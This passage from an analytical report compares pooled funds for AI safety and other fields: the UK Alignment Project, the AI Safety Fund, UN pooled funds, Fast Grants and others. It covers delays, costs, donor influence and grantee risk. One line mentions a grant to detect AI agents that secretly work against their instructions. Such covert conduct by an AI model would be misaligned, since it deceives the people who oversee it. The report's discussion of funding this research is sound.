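AISI planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. It announced the 60 projects in February, nearly seven months after the launch and more than five months after the first deadline. Some applicants may have heard earlier. OpenAI said its money would fund more of the proposals that had already passed review, so AISI may have approved some projects in November and held others until it had the money. At £450,000 each, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 of the 60.

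AISI's announcements give no payment dates, but its terms limit how early the money could arrive. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* states that AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the project has reported on agreed milestones. A project that signed its agreement in mid-November and started two weeks later would have waited until late December for its first payment. If it signed after the February announcement, the first payment would have come in April, almost seven months after the deadline.

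Payment in arrears gives AISI more control over grantees than most private funders in this field have, because AISI stops paying any project that stops reporting. This arrangement also favours universities, which can cover salaries while they wait. A new nonprofit with an 18-month grant of £450,000 would need to find £25,000 for each month's work before AISI reimbursed it. AISI will consider one advance payment, but only in exceptional circumstances.

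There has been no second round to compare with the first. In February the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications would reopen in the summer. By August it said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Rejected applicants had heard that they could revise their proposals and apply in a later round. A government programme can bring in expertise and money that private donors lack, but applicants can't rely on another round taking place.

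AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* says the fund aimed to decide within about 8 to 10 weeks of the first application. That is only a target, though, and AISI's planned timetable for the Alignment Project was just as short.

### What the Alignment Project's donors can do

Formally, AISI controls most of the selection. It publishes the priority research areas, although applicants can propose other relevant topics. AISI's Research Sponsors assess the first forms, a separate panel reviews the full applications, and a Selection Board makes the decisions. A Research Sponsor who has helped an applicant can't sit on the panel, to avoid what AISI calls "advocacy bias". Coefficient, by contrast, expects the same investigator to shape a grant and argue for it.

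The donors have considerable rights too:

- Each funder may review applications and score them by its own criteria.
- Partners, as well as AISI, may remove an application that fails due diligence.
- Funders other than AISI may attach different terms to their grants.
- Limits on publication depend on who is paying and on the project.

The first two rules appear in the application guidance, the third in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, and the fourth in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), also from the institute. Together, the four rules would allow a company to read and score a proposal to study its own models, which a separate administrator would normally prevent.

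These rules have innocent explanations, because the funders work under different limits and can't all pay for the same proposals. The coalition gives grants to nonprofits but offers venture capital to companies, and investors will want to choose what they own a share of. British subsidy law restricts some public grants made to businesses. AISI recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months, while projects across the coalition can run for up to two years.

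OpenAI says its grant didn't create a new selection process or influence the existing one. The timing supports this, because full applications closed in October and OpenAI announced its grant in February. But OpenAI may have been talking to AISI for months before that, and AISI's announcement doesn't list which donors funded which projects.

The size of OpenAI's contribution also limits the harm it could do by refusing to pay for a particular project. The other partners supplied £21.4 million. If AISI can assign that money freely, OpenAI could refuse to pay for projects worth up to that amount, about 47 average grants, before any project lost its funding. The companies would have more power if they acted together. If they supplied half the fund, projects would start to lose funding once the companies refused to pay for more than half of them. Restrictions on the other partners' money would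 lower these limits.

The power to remove an application on due diligence grounds is potentially more serious, because it could end the application's chances with every funder. But AISI's stated grounds are limited to financial instability, fraud risk and failure to meet the eligibility rules, and a company would find it hard to use these against a university professor whose research it disliked.

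Researchers may have more reason to worry about their ideas. They must let AISI and its partners process their applications, so a company might read an outsider's research plans before the work begins. Grantees own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others. A partner company could presumably benefit from that licence. This may be fine for safety techniques everyone should adopt, but it may be unfair to a start-up hoping to sell them.

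Applicants also had trouble seeing the full terms. AISI described its grant agreement as non-negotiable, but the page on how to apply had placeholder text where the link to the agreement should have been. A LessWrong user pointed this out in *Alex HT's Shortform*.

Some of the advisers have ties to donors or grantees. When the project began, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that Zico Kolter, a member of the advisory board, was also on OpenAI's board. Another member, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that AISI later chose as one of the 60 grantees. Bengio is among the best-known researchers in AI, and LawZero's work on systems that don't pursue goals of their own clearly fits the programme. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onward. It should also say whether advisers had any part in choosing grants and, if so, whether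 Bengio stepped aside.

AISI also has its own relationship with the companies. It boasts of "priority access to top models", which it needs for its research and which the companies can presumably withdraw. *Capacity* linked OpenAI's and Microsoft's contributions to questions about digital sovereignty, meaning how far a country controls the technology it relies on. That worry concerns Britain's dependence on American firms, and nobody seems to have published evidence that a donor changed a grant decision. AISI could answer most of the doubts by publishing which donors scored applications and how many each one removed.

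### The AI Safety Fund under Meridian

The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller than the Alignment Project. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* connects the fund to a pledge its members had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems.

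The Forum set the fund's main purpose, developing better ways to test the most capable models. The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, ran the fund and issued the calls for proposals. Its advisory committee was to include independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. The companies had therefore given up direct control but kept a role in the process.

Meridian promised that the fund was independent of its donors. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) said that critical views of the funders wouldn't rule out a proposal. It required applicants to meet a conflict-of-interest policy and linked to a template grant agreement so they could read the terms before applying. It also asked their permission before sharing proposals with other philanthropists. On these points, the AI Safety Fund protected applicants better than the Alignment Project did.

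One rule favoured the companies, however. The fund would pay only for research on model versions that developers had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The rule is practical because outsiders can't easily access unreleased models. But it means that the fund's researchers can't warn about a model before the public starts using it, when a warning would be most useful.

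The first round, in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached. Open calls followed in November and December, more than a year after the launch. They covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Biosecurity proposals were due on 20 January 2025 and AI agent proposals on 31 January.

### The donors' association takes over

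On 12 May 2025, before the results came out, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on a decline in upcoming work and funding conditions for American nonprofits. Like the Open Collective Foundation's closure, this left other people's projects in need of a new host. The Forum took over the fund.

On 11 December the Forum named 11 grantees, which had received more than $5 million in total, an average of at least $455,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, it had chosen them from over 100 proposals, so at most about 11% succeeded. The announcement came more than ten months after the deadlines, though some grantees probably had their decisions and money earlier. Two years after its launch, the fund had made two rounds of grants and still had money to spend.

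If applicants did wait until December, their grants lost about 27% of their value, at the illustrative loss of 3% a month. If a company could have paid the same researchers at once, the AI Safety Fund's choices would have to be about 37% more valuable to make up for the delay. For the Alignment Project's wait of just over five months, the choices would have to be about 17% more valuable. The AI Safety Fund could make up for its longer delay if independence made test results much more believable, as in the example with the friendly tester, but only if readers accept that the fund is independent.

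That is harder to accept since Meridian closed. The differences between the two funds now look like this:

| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A government institute | The donor companies' association |
| Who sets the topics | AISI | The Forum, formerly with Meridian |
| Who reviews proposals | AISI staff, then a separate panel and board | Meridian's evaluators until 2025; the Forum hasn't named their successors |
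| What company donors may do | See and score applications, and remove some on due diligence grounds | No published right to score or block, but their association manages the fund |
| Rule on publication | Depends on the funder and project | Open by default, with exceptions for risk and privacy |

In a notice preserved on a copy of its website, the AI Safety Fund presented its new manager's ties to industry as an advantage, praising the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research with emerging priorities. That connection could help researchers work on current problems and reach the engineers who can fix them. But donors had paid for a separate administrator, and applicants who had submitted proposals under Meridian's promise of independence got their results from an association that those donors had founded.

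The list of grantees offers some reassurance. It includes Apollo Research, which received money to detect AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, a subject that could embarrass any developer. Apollo and two other grantees, FAR.AI and SecureBio, have also had support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so they could survive if a company took offence. A small university group with no other funder would be at greater risk. Nobody outside the process can see which of the 90 or so rejected proposals were critical of the donors.

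The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Narrow projects give whoever defines the bottlenecks more control over what researchers study. The Forum could make these decisions more independent of the companies by letting a panel with no company employees choose both the topics and the grants, and by publishing the panel's names and conflict rules before the next call. A new outside administrator might cost too much with at most about $5 million left, but a panel of five people paid $10,000 each would cost about 1% of that.

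## Pooled funds in aid, science and foundation philanthropy

The AI Safety Fund has made two rounds of grants and the Alignment Project one, too few to judge pooled funding by. Governments and foundations have pooled money for much longer, and researchers have produced audits, budget studies and surveys of hundreds of funds, though only some of this evidence applies to AI safety.

### The UN's country-based pooled funds

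A country-based pooled fund collects donations from many governments for emergency relief in one country, such as Sudan or Ukraine. The UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) manages these funds and pays charities and UN agencies to do the work. The UN's internal auditors (OIOS) reported in *Audit of the management and oversight of country-based pooled funds* (2025) that the funds received $1.15 billion in 2024 and supported 1,103 projects, averaging about $850,000 each.

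The senior UN humanitarian official in the country approves each project. A board of donors, charities and UN agencies gives advice, and a committee of specialists ranks the proposals. OCHA's local office visits projects and checks their spending, while a branch at headquarters reviews budgets, financial reports and project audits.

These checks add two layers of cost, and some funds used to have a third:

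- Running the funds locally cost 3.1% of donations in 2024.
- The UN keeps a further 3% of what it pays out to partners.
- Six funds also paid 1% of donations to a separate UN office that acted as their administrator, until OCHA took over that job.

Under the current rules, $3.10 of every $100 a government gives goes to local management and about $2.80 to UN support costs. About 94% passes through to recipients, close to the share for an AI safety fund with a 5% fee. But recipients have overheads too. If a UN agency keeps 7% and passes the rest to an international charity that spends 13% of that on overheads, about $76 remains for the work.

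Interest is easier to overlook. The auditors estimated that the pooled funds earned about $84 million in interest in 2023 and 2024, more than the roughly $69 million that local management cost. OCHA moved this income to a reserve that it used to pre-finance other projects temporarily. Two large donors' contracts restricted the interest to the funds they supported, so OCHA had to track it separately. AI safety funds also hold money between rounds, so their donors should ask who keeps the interest.

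The auditors thought the costs were reasonable and the oversight effective overall, but OCHA's accounts to donors didn't consistently show local management costs.

### Speed and records in the UN funds

OCHA chooses projects in two ways. In a standard allocation, eligible organizations compete in a call for proposals. A reserve allocation is meant mainly for sudden emergencies, and only invited organizations can apply.

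| | Standard allocation | Reserve allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money, 2024 | 44% | 56% |
| Projects the auditors sampled | 35 | 25 |
| Sampled projects with no scorecard or similar record | 2 | 11 |

Most of the money therefore went through the emergency route. Of the 15 reserve allocations the auditors looked at, 10 had used a single invited partner for each project, and in five of those nobody had documented the reason for the choice. OCHA replied that scorecards weren't mandatory for reserve allocations and that every invited partner had already passed due diligence.

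The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants changed in a similar way, from a shortcut for urgent cases to the usual way into a round. A fund that creates a fast route should publish how much money goes through it. It could also ask for two sentences on why it chose each grantee, which would take very little work.

Closing a grant takes much longer than awarding it. OCHA's rules allow 270 days after a project ends for reports, an audit and any refund. By November 2025 OCHA had not closed 35% of the projects launched from 2016 to 2023, including 1,668 that began in 2021 or earlier. Some of the backlog was due to poor record-keeping, since 456 projects listed as under audit had already been audited. Other open projects involved late reports, unpaid refunds or suspected fraud.

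An earlier evaluation, OCHA (2019), covered 18 funds between 2015 and 2018. According to slides from IASC (2019), a forum of humanitarian organizations, standard rules had made the funds more transparent and consistent, but OCHA's central team was stretched and many people worried about slow recruitment. The evaluators also questioned whether the same guidance could suit both a fund of $10 million to $12 million and one of more than $200 million. The smaller size is close to what the Long-Term Future Fund granted in its busiest year, so an AI safety fund that copied the UN's full system of boards, field units and project audits would probably spend too much on it.

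Unlike most AI safety funds, the UN funds raise money from governments, 45 of which gave in 2024. No government wants to vet hundreds of charities in South Sudan itself, so Diamond's case for delegation is much stronger for these donors than for Coefficient. UN staff can also visit a project to see whether a clinic has opened or a family has received food, but visiting an alignment researcher's office reveals little about whether the research will help.

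The need for predictable money also applies to AI safety. Only 12% of the UN projects launched between 2022 and 2024 lasted more than a year, often because the funds didn't know what donors would give next. A pooled fund can't safely promise a researcher three years' salary if its own donors decide each year how much to give.

### *Passing the Buck* and the cost of a long chain

Much of the world's aid passes through a UN agency and then an international charity before it reaches a local organization. In *Passing the Buck*, Cabot Venton, Kuloba Warria and colleagues (2022) estimated what donors would save by paying local intermediaries instead. They wrote it for the Share Trust and the Warande Advisory Centre, which run a programme to strengthen local intermediaries and so have an interest in the answer. *Passing the Buck* doesn't propose getting rid of intermediaries, because governments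 can't manage thousands of small grants.

Their headline result is that local intermediaries could deliver aid 32% more cheaply. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start with $54 billion of government aid that went through UN agencies and international charities in 2018, and move a quarter of it, $13.5 billion, to local intermediaries.
2. Estimate how much of that quarter pays international staff. The answer is $4.5 billion.
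3. Divide this by 3.7, which allows for a lower cost of living and for the 40% that employers spend on benefits such as relocation. The salaries fall to $1.2 billion, a saving of $3.3 billion.
4. Estimate overheads under the present system at $2.3 billion. Give local intermediaries the same overhead rate as international charities, adjust for the cost of living, and their overheads come to $0.7 billion. The saving is about $1.7 billion.
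5. Count only 80% of the salary saving, because some salaries are already part of overheads.

This gives

(0.8 × $3.3 billion) + $1.7 billion ≈ $4.3 billion,

or 32% of the money moved.

These inputs are rough. The paper has no figure for salaries at international charities, so it uses 30%, an average for several kinds of aid donor whose figures ranged from 7% to 74%. It also puts international staff's share of UN salaries at 69%. But elsewhere it assumes that 44% of UN staff are international and earn six times local pay, which implies a share of about 83%. Using the lower share makes the estimated savings smaller.

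The 32% is often quoted as the cost of having too many intermediaries, but most of it comes from somewhere else. Rerunning the calculation with one change at a time gives this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Amount | Share of the money moved |
|---|---|---|
| One fewer organization charging overheads | $0.5 billion | 4% |
| No relocation and similar benefits for international staff | $1.0 billion | 8% |
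| Lower cost of living | $2.7 billion | 20% |
| Total | $4.3 billion | 32% |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. About 4 of the 32 points come from shortening the chain, and the rest come from paying people in cheaper places.

Later studies with real project budgets found smaller savings. Merrick's *Ukraine recovery could gain $256M from localizing aid, study finds* (2024) reports that locally run projects in the Ukraine Humanitarian Fund were 15.5% more cost-efficient. The Share Trust's *Passing the Buck, Economics of Localizing Aid* (2024) puts the saving at 13.6% for an $80 million fund in the Middle East. Devex's *There is a clear financial case for localizing aid* gives an average of 17% across four such studies, about half the modelled figure. The Share Trust also carried out the Ukraine and Middle East studies, so they aren't independent confirmation.

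None of these percentages measures whether people received better help. *Passing the Buck* estimates $183 billion in net benefits over eight years, but this assumes a return of $2.30 for each dollar spent, a figure taken from a model of earlier responses to drought in East Africa. The paper calls the estimate exploratory and acknowledges that there is very little empirical evidence on the benefits of local delivery. It also cites a Nigerian study of business training and malnutrition treatment, which found no consistent difference in cost per output between national and international charities.

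Their evidence on speed is suggestive but weak. Donor-funded programmes in 53 countries took an average of 123 days from each country's first COVID-19 case to provide assistance, while local groups often responded within weeks. The evidence about local groups is anecdotal, and a neighbourhood group handing out food has a simpler task than a government setting up a national payment scheme.

A transition fund to build the new system, assumed to cost $2.7 billion a year for eight years, would reduce the total saving over that period from $27.7 billion to $6.1 billion.

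An AI safety donor can't expect savings like these from cutting out a large grantmaker. Coefficient's staff cost less than 4% of its average grant on the earlier assumptions, so halving their pay would save less than 2%. The argument for local knowledge applies better to AI safety, where Manifund's regrantors fund people they already know. The argument is plausible in both fields, but nobody has tested it by comparing results.

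### What Bridgespan found about foundations' pooled funds

American foundations and wealthy individuals have their own pooled funds, which they usually call collaboratives. For *The Philanthropic Collaborative Landscape* (2025), the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that advises donors and collaboratives, contacted more than 500 collaboratives, and 310 replied to at least one of its surveys between 2022 and 2024. Some pool money, while others only direct their donors to particular projects. Together they distribute between $4 billion and $7 billion a year.

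Funds in the 2024 survey spent a median of 15% of their budgets on core operations, such as finance and management, and a median of 15% on other work, which can include research, coaching for grantees or events. A fund at both medians would pass about 70% of its budget on to grantees. Funds that give more than $25 million a year spend about five percentage points less on each category.

These intermediaries are expensive by the standards of AI safety, where several charge around 5%. On the break-even test, an intermediary that costs 15% must make grants about 18% better than the donor's own, even with no delay. At 30%, the grants must be 43% better, unless the coaching and events are worth what they cost. The comparison with AI safety funds is a little unfair, because a different donor has paid for the staff of some cheap ones, as happened with EA Funds. About three quarters of the collaboratives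 also had their early operating costs at least partly covered, and many aren't sure what will happen when that support ends.

Donors seem to join collaboratives for reasons other than saving money. Most of those who answered Bridgespan's *Survey of Donors to Philanthropic Collaboratives* (2025) wanted to find grantees, learn about a subject, meet other donors or take part in something larger than they could fund alone. Lower costs and shared risk ranked near the bottom of their reasons. More than 80% said the collaboratives had met or exceeded their expectations, although one donor complained that decisions were slow and that the group had to revisit its plans each time a member joined.

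Only 23 donors completed that survey, and nearly 70% of them had helped found a collaborative, so they can explain why enthusiasts use pooled funds but not why other donors stay away. Even so, half said that not knowing how to evaluate a collaborative over time was a barrier to giving more.

Bridgespan's best evidence on grantees comes from an older study, *Are Funder Collaboratives Valuable?* (Powell and Ditkoff, 2019). Its survey of people involved in ten collaboratives received replies from 95 funders and 330 grantees.

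| | Funders | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceeded costs | 92% | 80% |
| Expected benefits that they received (median) | 88% | 66% |
| Surveys sent | 167 | 966 |
| Share who replied | 57% | 34% |

Bridgespan chose the ten partly because they were strong, so the results show what good collaboratives can do. The results are also uncertain because only 34% of grantees replied. If 80% of those were satisfied, the figure for all grantees could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. It is probably not near either end, but organizations that had a bad experience may have been reluctant to tell a researcher working with their funders.

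Powell and Ditkoff also examined 15 collaboratives that had collapsed or struggled, most commonly because the funders wanted different things. Lightcone Commons has some protection against this because each funder can choose different grants from the same pool of applications. The Alignment Project is probably at greater risk because its funders include governments, companies and venture investors.

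### Fewer doors to knock on, and fewer forms to fill in

Grantees raise the main objection to pooling. If four foundations pool their money, a charity that could have asked each separately gets only one decision. Powell and Ditkoff found that some collaboratives had cut grantees off from foundations they already knew. One grantee worried about a "ganging up" when the group stopped supporting an organization, because the organization might lose other funding too.

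Hilary Pennington of the Ford Foundation, which helped pay for the study, took these complaints seriously in Inside Philanthropy's *Let's Help Funder Collaboratives Work Better for Grantees*. She wrote that collaboratives tend to concentrate money on a few organizations, and suggested longer grants for general costs and more help for small groups that aren't yet ready to apply.

Defenders reply that one application is less work than four. An example shows that both sides have a point. Suppose each of four foundations has a 20% chance of giving a project $100,000, and each application takes 20 hours. If the foundations pool their money, the project has a 20% chance of receiving $400,000 from one application.

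| | Four separate funders | One pooled fund | One form, four decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Average amount received | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Chance of receiving nothing | 41% | 80% | 41% |

The pooled fund saves 60 hours but almost doubles the risk of getting nothing. That is a serious problem for a small organization, which can survive on $100,000 but can't survive on nothing, whatever the average outcome. The example assumes that the four foundations decide independently. If they all ask the same two experts, they will mostly agree, and pooling will add much less risk for the grantee.

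In the last column, the funders share an application form but decide separately, so an applicant can apply once and still have several chances of funding. Lightcone Commons works roughly like this, although a bad comment from one evaluator could sway all its funders.

Surveys don't show that pooled funds save grantees much work. More than 60% of the grantees in Powell and Ditkoff's survey said the collaborative had placed no burden on them beyond what they expected from any funder, so most experienced neither a large saving nor a large burden. Some collaboratives added work by requiring a separate report for each member.

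A larger body of data comes from the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which surveys foundations' grantees. Its *Bridging the Gap* uses more than 56,000 responses to compare grants from intermediaries with grants from the foundations that often support them. The intermediaries' grants were somewhat smaller and less likely to last several years or cover general costs. *Intermediary Funders A Mixed Bag For Nonprofits* (Levey) reports a median grant of $75,000 from intermediaries and $150,000 from other funders. *You Know What They Say About Assumptions* (Bolduc, 2024) reports that grantees otherwise had similar experiences with both kinds of funder.

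These findings seem to conflict with Bridgespan's. More than half of the collaboratives Bridgespan surveyed said they offered some unrestricted support, and Bridgespan contrasted this with the 30% of foundation grantees who receive such support. But a fund can truthfully say it offers unrestricted grants even if it makes only a few. The Center counted what grantees reported receiving, so its figure is the better guide to what an applicant can expect.

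The smaller grants aren't necessarily a fault. Many donors use an intermediary because it can reach organizations too small for them to fund directly, as the Long-Term Future Fund did. Powell (2024, *Centering the Grantee Experience*) accepts that intermediaries on average serve grantees about as well as foundations do, but argues that the best serve them far better. She also points out that some donors might not give at all without an intermediary. Many Anthropic employees may be in that position. For such donors the alternative is no grant, so even an expensive fund can be worth having.

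### Fast Grants

Fast Grants, which began in April 2020 to pay for COVID-19 research, was the best-known recent attempt to speed up science funding. The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu ran it with money from several donors. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University hosted it, because Cowen already ran a small grant programme there and could use its payment system. Mercatus kept less than 3% for overheads.

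*What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), written by the program's organizers, reports that an application took less than half an hour to complete and that scientists in the first round had an answer within 48 hours. Later rounds took about two weeks, often because reviewers wanted to check earlier results. Fast Grants received about 4,000 serious applications in its first week and eventually made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million.

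If those 4,000 people were the only applicants, they would have spent about 2,000 hours on the forms. At the $50 an hour assumed in earlier sections, that time is worth $100,000, or 0.2% of the money given. The equivalent figure at grantmaking.ai was about 14% with five-hour applications. Fast Grants' much larger average grant explains part of the difference, and its shorter form explains most of the rest.

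When the Fast Grants organizers surveyed their grantees, 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had brought it forward by a few months. Grantees have an incentive to tell a funder that its money was essential, and they may not know what would have happened without it. If half of the 64% would have found other money, the share of projects that depended on Fast Grants falls to about a third, which would still be a very good result for such a cheap programme.

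The survey also left out rejected applicants, who could have shown whether similar projects went ahead without the money. There were about 4,000 applications for 260 grants, so there must have been many near misses. A follow-up comparing these with the weakest successful applications would have been more informative than surveying only the recipients.

AI safety funders can copy Fast Grants' short form and small group of trusted reviewers, and BlueDot's rapid grants already resemble this model. But Fast Grants' applicants were established scientists with university laboratories, an advantage that AI safety funders often lack. The universities employed the scientists' staff and received the money for them, and the fund could decide in two days because other institutions had already done much of the checking. A new graduate who wants six months' salary to study deceptive AI models has no such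 institution, so an AI safety fund has to judge the person as well as arrange the payment. In a pandemic, it might also be worth making some useless grants to get useful ones out quickly, but few AI safety projects would lose as much from a week's delay.

### The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers

Nuclear risk is closer to AI safety than food aid is, and some funders work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. In January 2026 the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications and gave them $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). The average award was about $453,000. The consortium's members include Longview, Carnegie, the donor adviser Founders Pledge and the funder PAX sapiens.

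The consortium comes close to the model in which applicants submit one form and several funders decide separately. It named the members that contributed to each grant. Longview supported ten of the 12 projects, Carnegie eight, PAX sapiens five and Founders Pledge one. Eleven projects had more than one funder, but Search for Common Ground's project had only Carnegie's support, so a project could be funded with only one backer.

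About 2.4% of applicants won a grant, less than a third of the Alignment Project's success rate of up to 7.5%. The cost to the others depends on how long they spent, which has to be assumed. With 500 applications and time worth $50 an hour, the totals are:

| Hours per application | Total hours | Value of the time | Share of the $5.44 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | $250,000 | 5% |
| 20 | 10,000 | $500,000 | 9% |
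| 40 | 20,000 | $1,000,000 | 18% |

Twenty hours per application seems a reasonable guess for a policy institute that has to agree on a budget and find partners. On that estimate, the applicants' work cost almost twice as much as a 5% fee would have. Each grant took about 42 applications and 833 hours of work, nearly 98% of it by unsuccessful applicants. They can reuse some of what they wrote, so not all of that time was wasted.

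A two-stage process like the Alignment Project's would cut the total considerably. If every applicant spent five hours on an outline and the best 40 then spent 20 hours each on a full proposal, the total would be 3,300 hours, or $165,000. The time spent applying is also a reason to publish the expected number of awards before the deadline, since many organizations would hesitate to spend 20 hours on a 2.4% chance of funding.

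The consortium published a report on who applied and how it reviewed them, and said it would use the lessons to make its second call clearer and fairer. Applicants to most AI safety funds would welcome the same information. Whether the shared call saved work overall depends on what the 500 applicants would have done otherwise. If each had applied to three of the members separately, the consortium saved them two applications each. But an open call also attracts people who would never have approached a foundation, and the time they spend applying adds to the total work, though finding such people is one of the best reasons to hold an open call.

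### Humanity AI

Ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and committed $500 million over five years. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, an outside organization, administers the fund. The details of its first grants come from *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), published on the website of Granted AI, which sells grant-writing software.

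Humanity AI announced its first $18.1 million on 12 May 2026, seven months after its launch. Of this, it gave $3 million to the research group Data & Society for a project with public libraries and reserved $10 million for an open call planned for that summer. The rest went to other organizations in grants of $500,000. Griffin gives their number as 12 in one place and nine in another, but names ten. Ten is most likely, since ten grants plus the other two sums come to $18 million.

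About $8 million had gone to named organizations by May, less than 2% of the commitment. At a steady $100 million a year, the total would have been about $58 million by then. Slow starts are common when ten institutions have to hire an administrator and agree on a strategy, and some members may have been making their own related grants in the meantime. The first grantees don't seem to have gone through a public competition, so the open call would have been the first chance for organizations outside the members' networks to get funding.

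Griffin expects grantees to apply once to the fund instead of approaching Ford, Mellon and MacArthur separately, which would save them much fundraising work. He adds that a rejection from the fund will matter more than one from a single foundation. This is the same trade-off as in the example with four funders, except that ten foundations are involved and the pool may become the main source of money for work on AI's social effects.

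For technical AI safety, Humanity AI is mostly useful as a comparison. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, and its first round included no research on how to make advanced systems safe. But a policy group that works on both safety and civil rights could apply, and might then have a funder that doesn't depend on Coefficient or on people who own shares in AI companies.

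### How much of this evidence measures results

Almost none of the evidence from these fields compares what people achieved with pooled money and without it.

| Finding | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| UN funds pass on about 94% before recipients' own costs | Audited cost figures |
| Reserve grants more often lack selection records | Auditors' sample of 60 projects |
| Local intermediaries are 32% cheaper | A model of salaries and overheads |
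| Local groups are about 14% to 17% cheaper | Project budgets |
| Intermediaries' grants are half as large | Reports from thousands of grantees |
| Benefits exceed costs for 92% of funders and 80% of grantees | A survey of ten strong collaboratives |
| 64% of Fast Grants projects needed the grant | Grantees' own estimates |
| Nuclear applicants' time was worth 9% of the awards | Assumed hours and wages |

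The first two findings are the most reliable, but they concern costs and record-keeping. An audit can show that a fund paid the right charity without showing that a different charity would have helped fewer people. The Nigerian comparison of costs per output comes closest to measuring results, and it found no consistent advantage for either kind of organization.

Funders could produce better evidence fairly cheaply. An oversubscribed fund could choose by lottery among applications that its reviewers rate about equally, then compare the winners with the losers two years later. A fund that makes only 12 grants a year would learn little this way, but BlueDot could learn a great deal, since it made 1,181 rapid grants in ten months.
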